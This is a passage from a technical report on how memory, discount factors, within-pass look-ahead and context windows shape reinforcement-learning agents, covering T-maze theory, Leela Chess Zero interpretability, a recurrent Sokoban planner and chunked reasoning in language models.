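Worst-case examples don't show how much memory matters in ordinary problems. In *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy* (1998), Loch and Singh trained memoryless agents on four problems that other researchers had used to study hidden states. Their learning method, Sarsa(λ), keeps a fading record of recent observations and actions during training, so a reward can change the value of several earlier choices at once. This reduces the problem that TD(0) has with aliased observations. The finished policy doesn't use the record and chooses each action from the current observation alone.

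In the first problem, an agent in a small grid sees the eight squares around it but not its position. The grid has 46 possible starting squares but only 30 distinct views. The learned memoryless policy takes 416 steps in total to reach the goal once from each starting square, only about 3% more than the 404 steps taken by an agent that knows its position.

The second problem is an office with 89 states, where the sensors give a correct reading only 70% of the time. The memoryless policy reached the goal within 251 steps in 77% of runs. The best earlier policy that used memory succeeded in 58.6% of runs, though its median run was shorter (51 steps instead of 73). The earlier methods had failed to find the best possible policy, because an agent can always ignore its memory and do as well as a memoryless one.

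Memory matters much more in the third problem, a grid of 11 squares with a goal in one corner and a penalty square just below it. The agent sees only whether there is a wall immediately to its left or right, unless it is at the goal or penalty. Three squares that are blocked on the left but open on the right look the same, and one of them is next to the penalty. To avoid the penalty, the best deterministic memoryless policy goes north in all three, so the agent can end up pushing against a wall until a random slip frees it. The average rewards per step were:

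| Policy | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Best deterministic memoryless policy | 0.024 |
| Learned randomised memoryless policy | 0.047 |
| Best policy using the current and previous observation | 0.112 |
| Best earlier result with memory | 0.12 |

The randomised policy comes from Williams and Singh's *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, also from 1998. Randomising doubled the reward, but remembering one observation increased it far more. Loch and Singh found that remembering a second observation brought no further gain.

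Williams and Singh found a more practical use for randomising in a simulated queue. Three types of job arrive, and each of three servers is fastest at one type. The agent sees the type of the waiting job but not how busy the servers are. If it always picks the fastest server, only 87% of jobs are placed, because the most common type fills up its server. The learned policy sends about a quarter of the jobs of that type to a slower server and places 95% of all jobs. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* cites later experiments that cast doubt on whether randomising has a general advantage. In these, deterministic memoryless policies came within 20% of the best return possible even with memory on 60% of a large set of test problems.

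Loch and Singh suggest that most well-designed engineering problems may have good policies that use little or no memory. Their four small test problems are weak support for such a broad claim, and these four are fairly easy to solve without memory. In the navigation tasks, the agent keeps getting new evidence about where it is. In the fourth problem, carrying supplies between two space stations, the observation includes which station the agent visited last. None of the four gives the agent information at the start that it needs much later.

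### When an agent has to remember

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that any agent that does well enough in certain problems must have memory. In these problems, the agent is in one of several worlds and has to work out which one from experience. Two of the worlds share a state but require different actions there, just as the T-maze junction requires a left turn in one case and a right turn in the other.

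Let $\rho$ be the minimum probability that a near-optimal policy reaches this shared state at a specified time in each world, and let $T$ be the latest such time. The gap is the amount of value, measured from the shared state onwards, that the agent loses by choosing a wrong action there. Now compare the agent's return in each world with the best return available to an agent that knows which world it is in. If the shortfall in every world is less than

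$$\tfrac12\,\rho\,\gamma^{T} \times \text{gap}$$

then the contents of the agent's memory on reaching the shared state must have different probability distributions in the two worlds.

The proof resembles the argument about the junction. If the distributions were the same, the agent would choose each action with the same probability in both worlds. No action is right in both, so the agent would choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them. Each wrong choice lowers the return from that point by at least the gap, and discounting to the start of the run multiplies this loss by at least $\gamma^T$. The agent reaches the state with probability at least $\rho$. Multiplying these together gives the threshold. In the T-maze with no penalty for reading the sign, $\rho$ and the gap are both 1, and a memoryless agent falls short by exactly the threshold.

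The theorem also sets a minimum difference between the agent's memories in the two worlds. With $\rho = 1$, a gap of 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T = 50$, the threshold is 0.30. An agent that falls short by at most 0.06 in both worlds must have memory distributions at least 0.80 apart, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

If the shared state comes at step 500 instead, the threshold falls to 0.003. The correct turn depends on memory just as much as it did at step 50, and a memoryless agent still gets it wrong half the time. But an objective with $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a reward 500 steps away less than 1% of its full weight, so the agent can be almost optimal by this measure despite these errors. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the threshold at step 500 is 0.30 again. A longer objective horizon therefore allows more distant choices to make memory necessary. The theorem doesn't rule out memory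 in agents whose shortfall is above the threshold, since they may store information that hardly affects their return.

Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in a small grid called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and the other going down. The agent sees its position and which end it has to reach. In one of the two worlds, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent can discover this only by trying them. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct end and loses 0.01 for each step. The researchers trained each type of agent eight times, for 5,000 runs each time.

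| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Memoryless | 19% |
| Sees the last three steps, including its own actions | 88% |
| Recurrent, two versions | 75% and 78% |
| Memoryless, but told whether the controls are swapped | 100% |

A memoryless agent can solve the task when its input contains the missing fact (last row). A very short memory is enough when the agent can test the controls at the fork (second row). In the T-maze, the agent can't go back to reread the sign, so it has to remember the sign for the whole length of the corridor.

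The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell from an agent's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. On the first arrival at the fork, it did no better than chance for any of the four agents they tested, because nothing in the corridor reveals the answer. After the agent had tried an arm and come back, the classifier was right 97–100% of the time for agents with memory, but still only 50% of the time for the memoryless agent.

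ForkWorld illustrates the mechanism better than it illustrates the theorem. An agent that knew about the controls would pass the fork only once, so the theorem applies to the first arrival. No agent, with or without memory, has learned anything by then, so none can come within the threshold. The experiment shows how memory helps an agent correct a wrong turn.

The memoryless agent's 19% success rate also overstates how much forgetting hurts performance. An agent that picked an arm at random and kept to it would succeed half the time. The trained agent did worse because it often hovered around the fork until time ran out. Yamin and colleagues attribute this hovering to conflicting training signals from the two worlds.

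The stated ceiling for a memoryless agent is 50%, but an agent that can turn back could do better. Suppose each arm has one cell between the fork and its end, and the goal is at the top. At the fork, the agent presses "up" 80% of the time and "down" otherwise. In the middle cell of the upper arm, it presses "up" or "down" with equal probability, and in the middle cell of the lower arm, it always presses "down". With normal controls, it succeeds two times in three. With swapped controls, pressing "down" in the lower arm takes it back to the fork, so with enough time it always succeeds. When the agent is in the lower arm, it is usually because the controls are swapped, so its position carries some of the information it can't remember. A time limit and a penalty for each step would reduce this advantage.

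### When a shorter objective horizon works better

An agent that can't use information later may also have less reason to value distant rewards. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) studied how hiding part of the state affects the best discount factor.

Even in fully observed problems, an agent that learns from limited data has an inaccurate model of its environment. A large $\gamma$ lengthens the objective horizon, which gives those inaccuracies more chance to affect the agent's choices. A small $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight but may reduce the effect of some of these errors. The best $\gamma$ for training can therefore be smaller than the one that reflects the designer's goals.

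Lefebvre and Durand argue that a small $\gamma$ often does less harm under partial observability. When several states look the same, the agent can distinguish fewer futures, and its actions have less influence over which one occurs. To test this, they generated 10,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions each. They merged the states into eight, six, four, two or one observations and found the best policy that used only the latest observation. For each problem, they identified the discount factor above which the best policy stopped changing.

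This discount factor tended to fall as more states were merged. When all states were merged into a single observation, a myopic agent ($\gamma = 0$) did as well as any other. The loss from using too small a $\gamma$ also shrank, on average, as the agent saw less.

These results depend on a simplification by Lefebvre and Durand, who treated all the states behind an observation as equally likely, regardless of the agent's past behaviour. In a real environment, an agent's behaviour affects which hidden states it ends up in. For example, a blind agent in a corridor can reach a reward fifty steps away by always going east, and it needs a large $\gamma$ for this to be worthwhile. The simplification leaves out such cases, which probably makes short horizons look better than they are.

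Lefebvre and Durand avoided this simplification in a second experiment, in which they trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart using PPO, the learning algorithm from the time-limit experiments described earlier. They added random noise to the agent's readings and tried five discount factors from 0 to 0.98, training ten agents for each combination of noise level and discount factor. With accurate readings, the largest discount factor gave the best results. With moderate noise, a smaller one could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task.

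This is one simple task, and the theory behind the paper covers only finite state spaces. The paper shows that a shorter objective horizon can be better for an agent that sees poorly, but not that it is better for every such agent. In the T-maze, an agent with one bit of memory has reason to accept a penalty to read a sign only if its objective gives enough weight to the reward at the far end. The agents with long memories described earlier in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* showed the same pattern. If a designer removes an agent's memory, a smaller $\gamma$ may become sensible for training, but the objective horizon stays the same until the designer changes it.

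## Look-ahead within one decision and across recurrent steps

An agent that receives the full state still has to turn it into an action. In the fifty-step walk, a designer chose the actions beforehand and the agent only looked them up in a table. Chess has far too many positions for such a table, so a chess-playing network has to choose moves in positions that never came up in training. If it is memoryless, it also has to start its analysis over each turn, because it can't keep partial results from the turn before.

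A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in the output of earlier ones. Without recurrence, the input goes through the layers once, and the number of layers is the same for easy and hard decisions. If such a network makes good long-range choices, it may represent future steps in its layers, encode regularities in its weights that make looking ahead unnecessary (for example, that giving away a queen usually loses), or do both.

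### What a single pass can compute

Looking ahead a hundred steps doesn't always take a hundred layers. Suppose a network has to find the shortest route through a building and has room for a table of distances between all pairs of rooms. Let $d_k(i,j)$ be the length of the shortest route from room $i$ to room $j$ that takes at most $k$ steps. Then

$$d_{2k}(i,j) = \min_m \big[\, d_k(i,m) + d_k(m,j) \,\big]$$

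where $m$ is the room at which the two halves of the route meet. Each round of this calculation handles all pairs at once and doubles the length of the routes covered, so ten rounds are enough for routes of 1,024 steps. But the table has a million entries for a building with 1,000 rooms, and a table of all pairs of chess positions is out of the question. Longer routes also need more rounds, while a trained network has a fixed number of layers.

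Complexity theory gives a more general version of this limit. A threshold circuit is a network of simple logic gates, some of which output the majority of their inputs. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a constant number of layers, however large the input, and a number of gates that grows polynomially. The larger class $\mathsf{TC}$ lets the number of layers grow as a power of the logarithm of the input size. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) calls a problem "inherently serial" if it lies outside $\mathsf{TC}$. Most complexity theorists believe that an ordinary computer can solve some inherently serial problems in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

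Earlier work cited by Liu and colleagues showed that transformers and other standard networks belong in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ if their depth and numerical precision are fixed and their width grows only polynomially. Adding recurrence, repeating layers, or letting the model write out intermediate steps takes it beyond this class. Liu and colleagues also prove that good decisions require serial computation in some MDPs.

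An MDP can contain a serial problem. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs MDPs whose states include a description of a logic circuit and its input. The natural way to find the circuit's output is to work through the gates in order, because each gate depends on earlier ones. The paper proves that deciding whether an action's optimal value is 1 is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. If a shallow circuit could decide this, every problem solvable in polynomial time would be easy to parallelise, which few experts believe.

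However, choosing the best action can be easier than computing its value. Suppose an agent evaluates one gate of a circuit per step and the environment records the result. The agent can pick any gate whose inputs are known, even though predicting the circuit's final output from the start would be hard.

*On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) shows that, for some MDPs with short descriptions, no polynomial-size circuit of any depth can represent an optimal policy unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. So extra layers don't always solve the problem either.

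These results concern the worst case as problems grow without limit. A chessboard always has 64 squares, so the results don't rule out a 15-layer network that plays perfectly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may also solve most cases that come up in practice, or give approximate answers that are good enough.

Training can also do serial computation in advance, as value iteration did for the fifty-step walk. A network can store regularities it has learned about whole classes of positions. The complexity argument matters most for unusual positions where these regularities fail and only a step-by-step calculation gives the right answer.

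### A chess network that sees only the current board

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate set of internal activations for each of the 64 squares. It reaches a rating of over 2,600 on the chess site Lichess using one forward pass per position.

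The original network also receives earlier board positions. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to work without them, so the version they studied receives only the current board, along with castling rights and similar information. This version is therefore a memoryless policy, and any look-ahead has to happen within one pass. Cruz (2025) used the same version in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and described its performance as equivalent to the original's.

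Jenner and colleagues tested the network on puzzles with a single winning move. In one, White moves a knight, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook. The paper counts each side's turn as a move, so this sequence is three moves long. From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a smaller, weaker version did not, because these were the most likely to require look-ahead.

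Their main method was activation patching. They changed the board slightly, such as by removing a piece, in a way that altered the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They ran the network on both boards, then reran it on the original board with the activations for one square at one layer replaced by those from the altered board. If the correct move became much less likely, the replaced activations must have held information that the network needed.

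The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would lower 50% to 37%. In later layers, the most important square was the one where the first move would land.

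The researchers found an attention head in layer 12 that helps make this shift. Attention heads move information between positions in a transformer, which here are squares, and this head often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the attention value for this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million such values, reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.

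Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between, such as squares a knight's move apart. If the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of its landing square, so the network could still represent the move but not its consequences. Blocking the heads for the piece that made the third move reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

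Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple model that reads information from a network's activations. Given the landing square of the first move, it identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. A probe trained on a network with random weights reached only 15%, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself. The patching experiments showed that the network used this information, which a probe alone can't establish.

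These experiments show that a memoryless policy can have a look-ahead depth above zero, but not how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. The researchers chose difficult puzzles that the network had solved. In 83% of these puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. The researchers did not work out the full algorithm or test whether the network compares different lines of play.

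Cruz studied 609 puzzles with two possible lines of play and found that disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. He also found that the fifth move, and to some extent the seventh, affected the network's choice, counting both players' moves. His probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh their accuracy was low, though still better than on a random network. Cruz suggests that seven moves is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

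The mechanism also varied with the type of position. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent replied by capturing the piece that had just moved. In puzzles where the reply landed on a different square, no single head had a strong effect. The network may therefore have learned several partial methods that work for common tactical patterns instead of one general procedure for looking ahead.

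A chess game can continue for dozens of moves beyond the network's look-ahead. The network was trained to match the results of an earlier engine's search, so its weights can also encode estimates of which positions tend to win. Its objective horizon can therefore be much longer than its look-ahead depth.

The network doesn't have to store its plan between turns either. After the knight sacrifice and the capture, it receives a new board and finds the rook's checkmate from that board alone, just as the agent in the fifty-step walk chose at every cell to keep walking.

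### When the network finds the right move but plays another

Looking ahead correctly doesn't guarantee that the network acts on the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested which move the same Leela network would choose if it stopped after each layer, by switching off the contributions of all later layers and reading the usual output. In a tournament between these versions, the network's rating was about 1,080 after 11 layers and 2,270 after all 15. The shortened versions are at some disadvantage because the network wasn't trained to choose a move before the final layer.

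In some puzzles, the correct move was the network's top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles", though the term does not refer to memory between turns. They collected 8,648 of them using the same selection rules that gave them 23,601 solved puzzles. They also required the network to find the later moves of the solution when given the earlier ones. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead.

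The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these positions. The third move's landing square had a large effect, and a probe identified it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The problem arose mostly at the end, since 63% of the forgotten puzzles were still solved just before the last feed-forward step.

The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, which is useful in most games but wrong in these positions. To test this, they adjusted the activations near the end of the network so that it put less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it fixed 519 and broke 129. The adjustment helps on balance, but preferring safety is right in some puzzles.

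The training objective does not seem to have rewarded safe play in these positions. When the researchers ran the search that produces the network's training targets, it put 93% of its weight on the correct move. The network also outputs an estimate of who will win, and in 97% of cases this estimate was better for the position after the correct move than for the position after the chosen one. Evaluating both positions would take extra passes through the network, as an engine's search does.

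Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a similar mistake in a newer Leela network. White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. The researchers traced the internal features supporting each candidate move and found that the network had put too much weight on a defensive consideration. This is a single position, but it shows that even one step of look-ahead can be unreliable in a network that plays at grandmaster level.

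### What recurrence adds

The activations that a recurrent network carries between steps can retain observations that are no longer visible, as the previous section described. They also let a calculation continue across steps, so a network with nine layers per step can put an input through 90 layers in ten steps. (Opaque serial depth, a measure used in some safety proposals, is the length of the longest such chain that doesn't pass through readable text.) The activations can also store a plan, so the network doesn't have to recompute it at every step.

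Liu and colleagues use an example from video prediction to show how memory can save computation. A model that keeps track of a ball behind a wall only has to move it forward one frame at a time, while a model that loses track of it has to reconstruct everything that has happened since the ball was last visible.

The puzzle game Sokoban lets researchers study the extra computation and the stored plan separately from memory of past observations. The player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target square. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. The whole puzzle is always visible, so apart from the time limit, the current grid shows everything that matters for future play. By the theorem on MDPs, some memoryless policy would therefore play as well as any other policy. If recurrence helps a real network here, it is because the network can't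 compute the best action in one pass.

### A plan that improves while the agent walks in circles

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a recurrent network with 1.29 million parameters that runs three layers three times at each step of the game. They trained it by reinforcement learning on levels with four boxes in a ten-by-ten grid. The agent lost 0.1 reward for each step and gained 1 for each box placed on a target and 10 for finishing the level.

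The researchers trained a probe to read the direction in which the network would later push a box from each square. The probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. When they edited the activations so that the probe would read a different direction, the box went that way about half the time. The success rate was 82.5% if they counted an edit as successful when at least one alternative direction worked without getting the box stuck. So the network's activations contain a plan that influences what it does.

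The network's plan improves when it can compute for longer before acting. The researchers showed the network the first image several times before letting it move. Six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7% and made the plan longer and more accurate. The gains were largest on levels with long solutions. In levels that the agent could solve only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them, which could block the rest of the solution. The extra computation made the agent less short-sighted, even though it received no new information and its objective stayed the same.

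The agent had also learned to get this extra time for itself. It sometimes walked in a small circle without touching a box, usually in the first five steps of a level, even though each step cost 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing, and they ran several tests of whether it served to give the network more time to compute:

- The plan was less accurate than usual when a circle began, and it improved about 60% faster per step during circles than at other times.
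- Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels.
- When they retrained the network with a waiting action that cost less than moving, it waited more and walked in circles less.

Some circles were probably accidental, but these results are hard to explain unless most circles helped the network to plan. A deterministic memoryless agent couldn't gain anything by circling, because when it returned to its starting square, it would receive the same image, choose the same action and repeat the circle until time ran out.

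It is less clear whether the network searches, meaning that it generates several plans and compares their values. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it does, but they have low confidence in this result. They also found a plan that influenced behaviour in a network without recurrence, so a network doesn't need recurrence to represent a plan.

### How the network stores its plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later explained much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each square of the puzzle. Many channels stand for a direction. A high number at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right. The researchers identified 59 of these "path channels", which together hold the plan.

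The network builds a path from both ends. It marks the first few squares next to each box and target, then extends these marks square by square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it if it reaches a dead end. When two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other. If two boxes have to cross the same square at different times, separate long-term channels hold the second box's direction until the first box has passed.

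The researchers tested how much the network depended on its stored plan by erasing the contents of selected channels at every step and having the network recompute them from the latest image.

| Channels erased | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The erased information was a plan for the future, and the image still showed the full current state. Losing memory can therefore shorten an agent's plans even when it sees the full state, if it can't rebuild the plan in a single step. But this network was trained with memory. A network trained without it might learn to do more of its planning in each step, so the drop in the table probably overstates the loss from leaving out recurrence from the start.

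Extra thinking steps lengthen the plan only up to a point. In the 2024 study, researchers adapted the network to larger grids and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved them on grids up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, no matter how many thinking steps it had. In the 2025 study, researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, and the network then solved a level on a 40-by-40 grid. This suggests the marks had been too weak to sustain a long path.

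The training objective subtracts 0.1 for every step, so a longer route is worth less, but the path channels don't contain this penalty. The network tends to take the shorter route because the marks for that route connect the box to the target sooner. The researchers made it take the longer of two routes by interfering with this process. The agent's behaviour roughly matches its objective here, but one can't infer the objective's horizon from how the agent plans.

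### Long memory without long foresight

The Sokoban network learned to use its memory for planning, but more memory doesn't ensure that training will make an agent more far-sighted. Ni and colleagues tested this in 2023 by varying memory length separately from credit assignment length, the number of future steps it takes for the best action to earn more total reward than the alternatives. They compared agents built on transformers with ones built on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network.

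In the Passive T-Maze, where a signal at the start shows which way to turn at the end, the transformer agents succeeded at every length up to 1,500 steps. The LSTM agents did worse than a good memoryless policy once the maze reached about 250 steps. The agents got immediate feedback on every move, because they were penalized whenever they fell behind schedule in the corridor and rewarded right after a correct turn.

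The researchers then moved the signal one step to the left of the starting point. In this Active T-Maze, the agent must first step away from the goal to read the signal. The detour carries no penalty, and the task has no discounting, so the final reward counts in full. But the benefit of that first step appears only at the end. Both types of agent failed when the run was 250 steps long.

The transformer agents failed to learn that the first step to the left was worth taking. Lack of memory can't explain their failure, since they could remember a signal for six times as long in the passive version. They also reached the junction, so they weren't getting lost on the way.

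The learning method helps explain this. The agents learned from estimates of future reward, and in the simplest such method, TD(0), each update passes information about a reward back by one step. Ni and colleagues note that credit assignment length corresponds to the number of these updates needed before the best action has the highest estimated value. A transformer can connect a decision to an observation 1,500 steps earlier in a single operation, but that doesn't give the learning method a similar shortcut from a reward to the action that made it possible.

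Transformers outperformed LSTMs at credit assignment lengths of around 100 steps, and adding layers improved them further up to about that length. Over longer distances, extra layers didn't help, and four layers were no better than two. Results were similar in Key-to-Door, where the agent must pick up a key, spend time collecting apples and then use the key to open a door.

Even when a task required only memory, the agents didn't always learn to use it. In Passive Visual Match, the agent sees a colour, collects apples, and then receives a bonus for choosing the door of that colour. When the transformer agents had to remember the colour for more than 120 steps, they chose the right door only about a third of the time, close to what the best memoryless policy achieves, although they collected more apples than the LSTM agents. The apples made up most of the total reward on long runs, so the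 agents gained little by learning to remember the colour.

These networks were small, with at most four layers, and Ni and colleagues trained them for at most ten million steps. The results don't show what larger networks or other training methods can achieve, but they do show that an agent with memory may not gain the benefits calculated in the previous section. The best policy for an agent with one bit of memory is to read the sign and remember it. The agent may still learn to walk past the sign if training doesn't connect the reward at the end of the corridor to a choice made at the beginning.

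## What a context window adds and where it runs out

The transformer agents that remembered a signal for 1,500 steps did so by rereading their earlier input. A language model works the same way. It takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its weights don't change during use, so the same text gives the same probabilities. In that sense it is a memoryless policy whose input is everything in its context window.

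The system then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz et al., 2025) describes this as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far, the action is the next token, and each transition appends that token to the text. If the task is a maths problem, nothing outside the text matters, so the text is a complete state and the model needs no other memory, but the state grows with every token.

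A language model has a long memory if we count only the newest token as its input, and no memory if we count the whole window. Most systems store intermediate results for earlier tokens to save computation, but the model can recompute them from the text, so they add no information as long as that text stays in the window.

Feeding each token back in also lets the model compute for longer than one pass allows. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to look up a series of numbers and add them. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably handle even four numbers when it had to answer at once. R1, its counterpart trained to write out its reasoning first, handled over 100.

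### A window in the T-maze

Suppose an agent can read its last $k$ observations and the actions between them. A fixed rule that maps each such window to an action is a memoryless policy for a larger problem, in which the window replaces the state. Lusena, Li and colleagues (1999) make the same point in *My Brain is Full* about any limited memory, which includes the clock, the bit and the counter described earlier.

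A window is an inflexible way to use memory, because it keeps whatever is recent and drops whatever is old. In the T-maze, a sign at the entrance shows which way to turn at the junction. Suppose the junction is 20 steps from the sign. An agent that can read its last 21 observations still has the sign in its window at the junction and succeeds every time. With 20 observations, the sign has dropped out and the agent succeeds half the time, although one bit of memory storing the direction would be enough at any distance.

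Planning with windows also takes a lot of computation. With four possible observations and three actions, there are about 20 billion possible windows of ten observations and the nine actions between them, although most may never occur. Storing a single bit of memory instead only doubles the number of states.

The agent can sometimes keep information for longer than its window allows by repeating it. A language model with a window of 1,000 tokens could write "the sign pointed left" every 500 tokens and still have that information after a million tokens. Its memory length, as Ni and colleagues define it, hasn't changed, because each choice still depends on at most 1,000 tokens. This works only if the agent's actions can leave a trace in its window and it copies accurately. If each copy is right with probability 0.999, the sentence is still correct after 100 copies about 90% of the time.

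### When a short window is enough

Often the agent loses little by forgetting. Suppose two observers watch the corridor robot described at the beginning of this report, which sees the same picture in cells 1, 2 and 4. One observer initially considers the three cells equally likely. The other gives cell 1 a probability of 80% and the other two 10% each. If both update correctly after the robot moves east six times without finding the goal, the first puts 99% on cell 4 and the second 94%.

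After six moves, their beliefs are nearly the same despite starting out different, so an agent that remembered only those moves would be almost as well informed as one that remembered more. The procedure for updating a belief is called a filter, and a filter is stable if different starting beliefs converge when updated with the same observations and actions. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) relates the loss from using a finite window to how fast the beliefs converge, and gives a condition under which the loss shrinks exponentially as the window grows.

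Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, give an explicit bound. They treat the last $k$ observations, with the actions between them, as the state of a new MDP, which they estimate from experience and solve. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the part of the loss that comes from the window itself is at most

$$\frac{4(1-\rho)^{k-1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \rho = S\alpha\beta$$

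where $S$ is the number of states. Every action must be able to lead from any state to any state, with a probability of at least $\alpha$. Every observation must be possible in every state, with a probability of at least $\beta$. Errors in estimating the new MDP add to this loss.

With four states, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.25$, $\rho$ is 0.2, so each extra step in the window cuts the bound by a fifth. At $\gamma = 0.9$, returns lie between −10 and 10, and a window of 28 steps guarantees a loss of at most 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the returns are ten times as large, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 takes 39 steps. The objective horizon has gone from about 10 steps to about 100, but the window needs only 11 more. (These are worst-case guarantees, and a much shorter window may do as well in practice.)

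The T-maze breaks both assumptions. The reward never changes arms during a run, so some transitions have probability zero, and the agent never sees the junction while it is in the corridor. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are therefore zero, $\rho$ is zero, and a longer window doesn't reduce the bound at all.

*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) drops the assumption that every action might lead to any state, which seems demanding. It makes an assumption about the sensors instead, that any two different beliefs about the current state lead to noticeably different predictions about the next observation. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise meets this condition. The expected difference between two observers' beliefs then shrinks exponentially, and the window that an almost optimal policy needs grows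 only logarithmically with the length of the run.

So an agent can forget old observations without doing worse if the world changes enough to make them irrelevant, or if new observations keep providing the same information. The second condition probably explains why Loch and Singh found that short memories were enough in their navigation problems. Neither condition holds in the T-maze, because the reward's location stays fixed and nothing the agent observes after the sign reveals it.

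### Starting again with a note

Many language model tasks are more like the T-maze, since an instruction or discovery near the beginning can matter at the end. An agent can still keep working beyond one context window if something carries the important information into the next.

For example, a model can repeatedly summarise its reasoning and continue from the summary alone. Aghajohari and colleagues describe an earlier method, InftyThink, that trains a model to do this on a dataset of prepared examples. *InftyThink+* (2026) develops the approach with reinforcement learning.

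Alternatively, a program can rebuild the model's input from a stored record before each decision. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent system whose planning model starts a new session at each call. The program keeps a full record but shows the planner only the open tasks, anything they depend on, four recently closed tasks, six recent observations and a few other items. An old finding can therefore be in the record but missing from the planner's input.

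In these systems, the model is a memoryless policy over the task and a note, just as the robot with the key was a memoryless policy over its position and one bit. The hard part is deciding what to put in the note. A window holds everything recent, useful or not, whereas a summary can hold an old fact indefinitely, but only if the model recognises that the fact is worth keeping when it writes the summary. In the T-maze, the model would have to write down the direction of the sign long before it needed it at the junction. A model trained by reinforcement learning might not learn to do this if the reward comes too long after the summary, which is the credit assignment problem again.

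### Reasoning in chunks

*The Markovian Thinker* tests how little a model has to carry over while it solves a problem. Its method, Delethink, works as follows:

1. The model reads the problem and writes up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning.
2. If it hasn't finished, the system clears the window. It puts back the problem, the first hundred tokens of the reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens.
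3. The model writes up to 4,000 more tokens, and the system repeats the second step.

With five chunks, the model can write 24,000 tokens in total without ever having more than about 8,000 tokens of reasoning in view. At each reset, the system also discards the stored intermediate results and recomputes them from the remaining text. Otherwise they would still reflect the deleted text, and information could pass between chunks without appearing in the note.

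Aghajohari and colleagues trained a small model, R1-Distill 1.5B, on about 40,000 competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer within the limit and 0 otherwise. They did not tell the model what to write in the last 4,000 tokens. A model that left an important result further back would lose it at the reset and tend to earn less reward, so training favoured keeping such results near the end.

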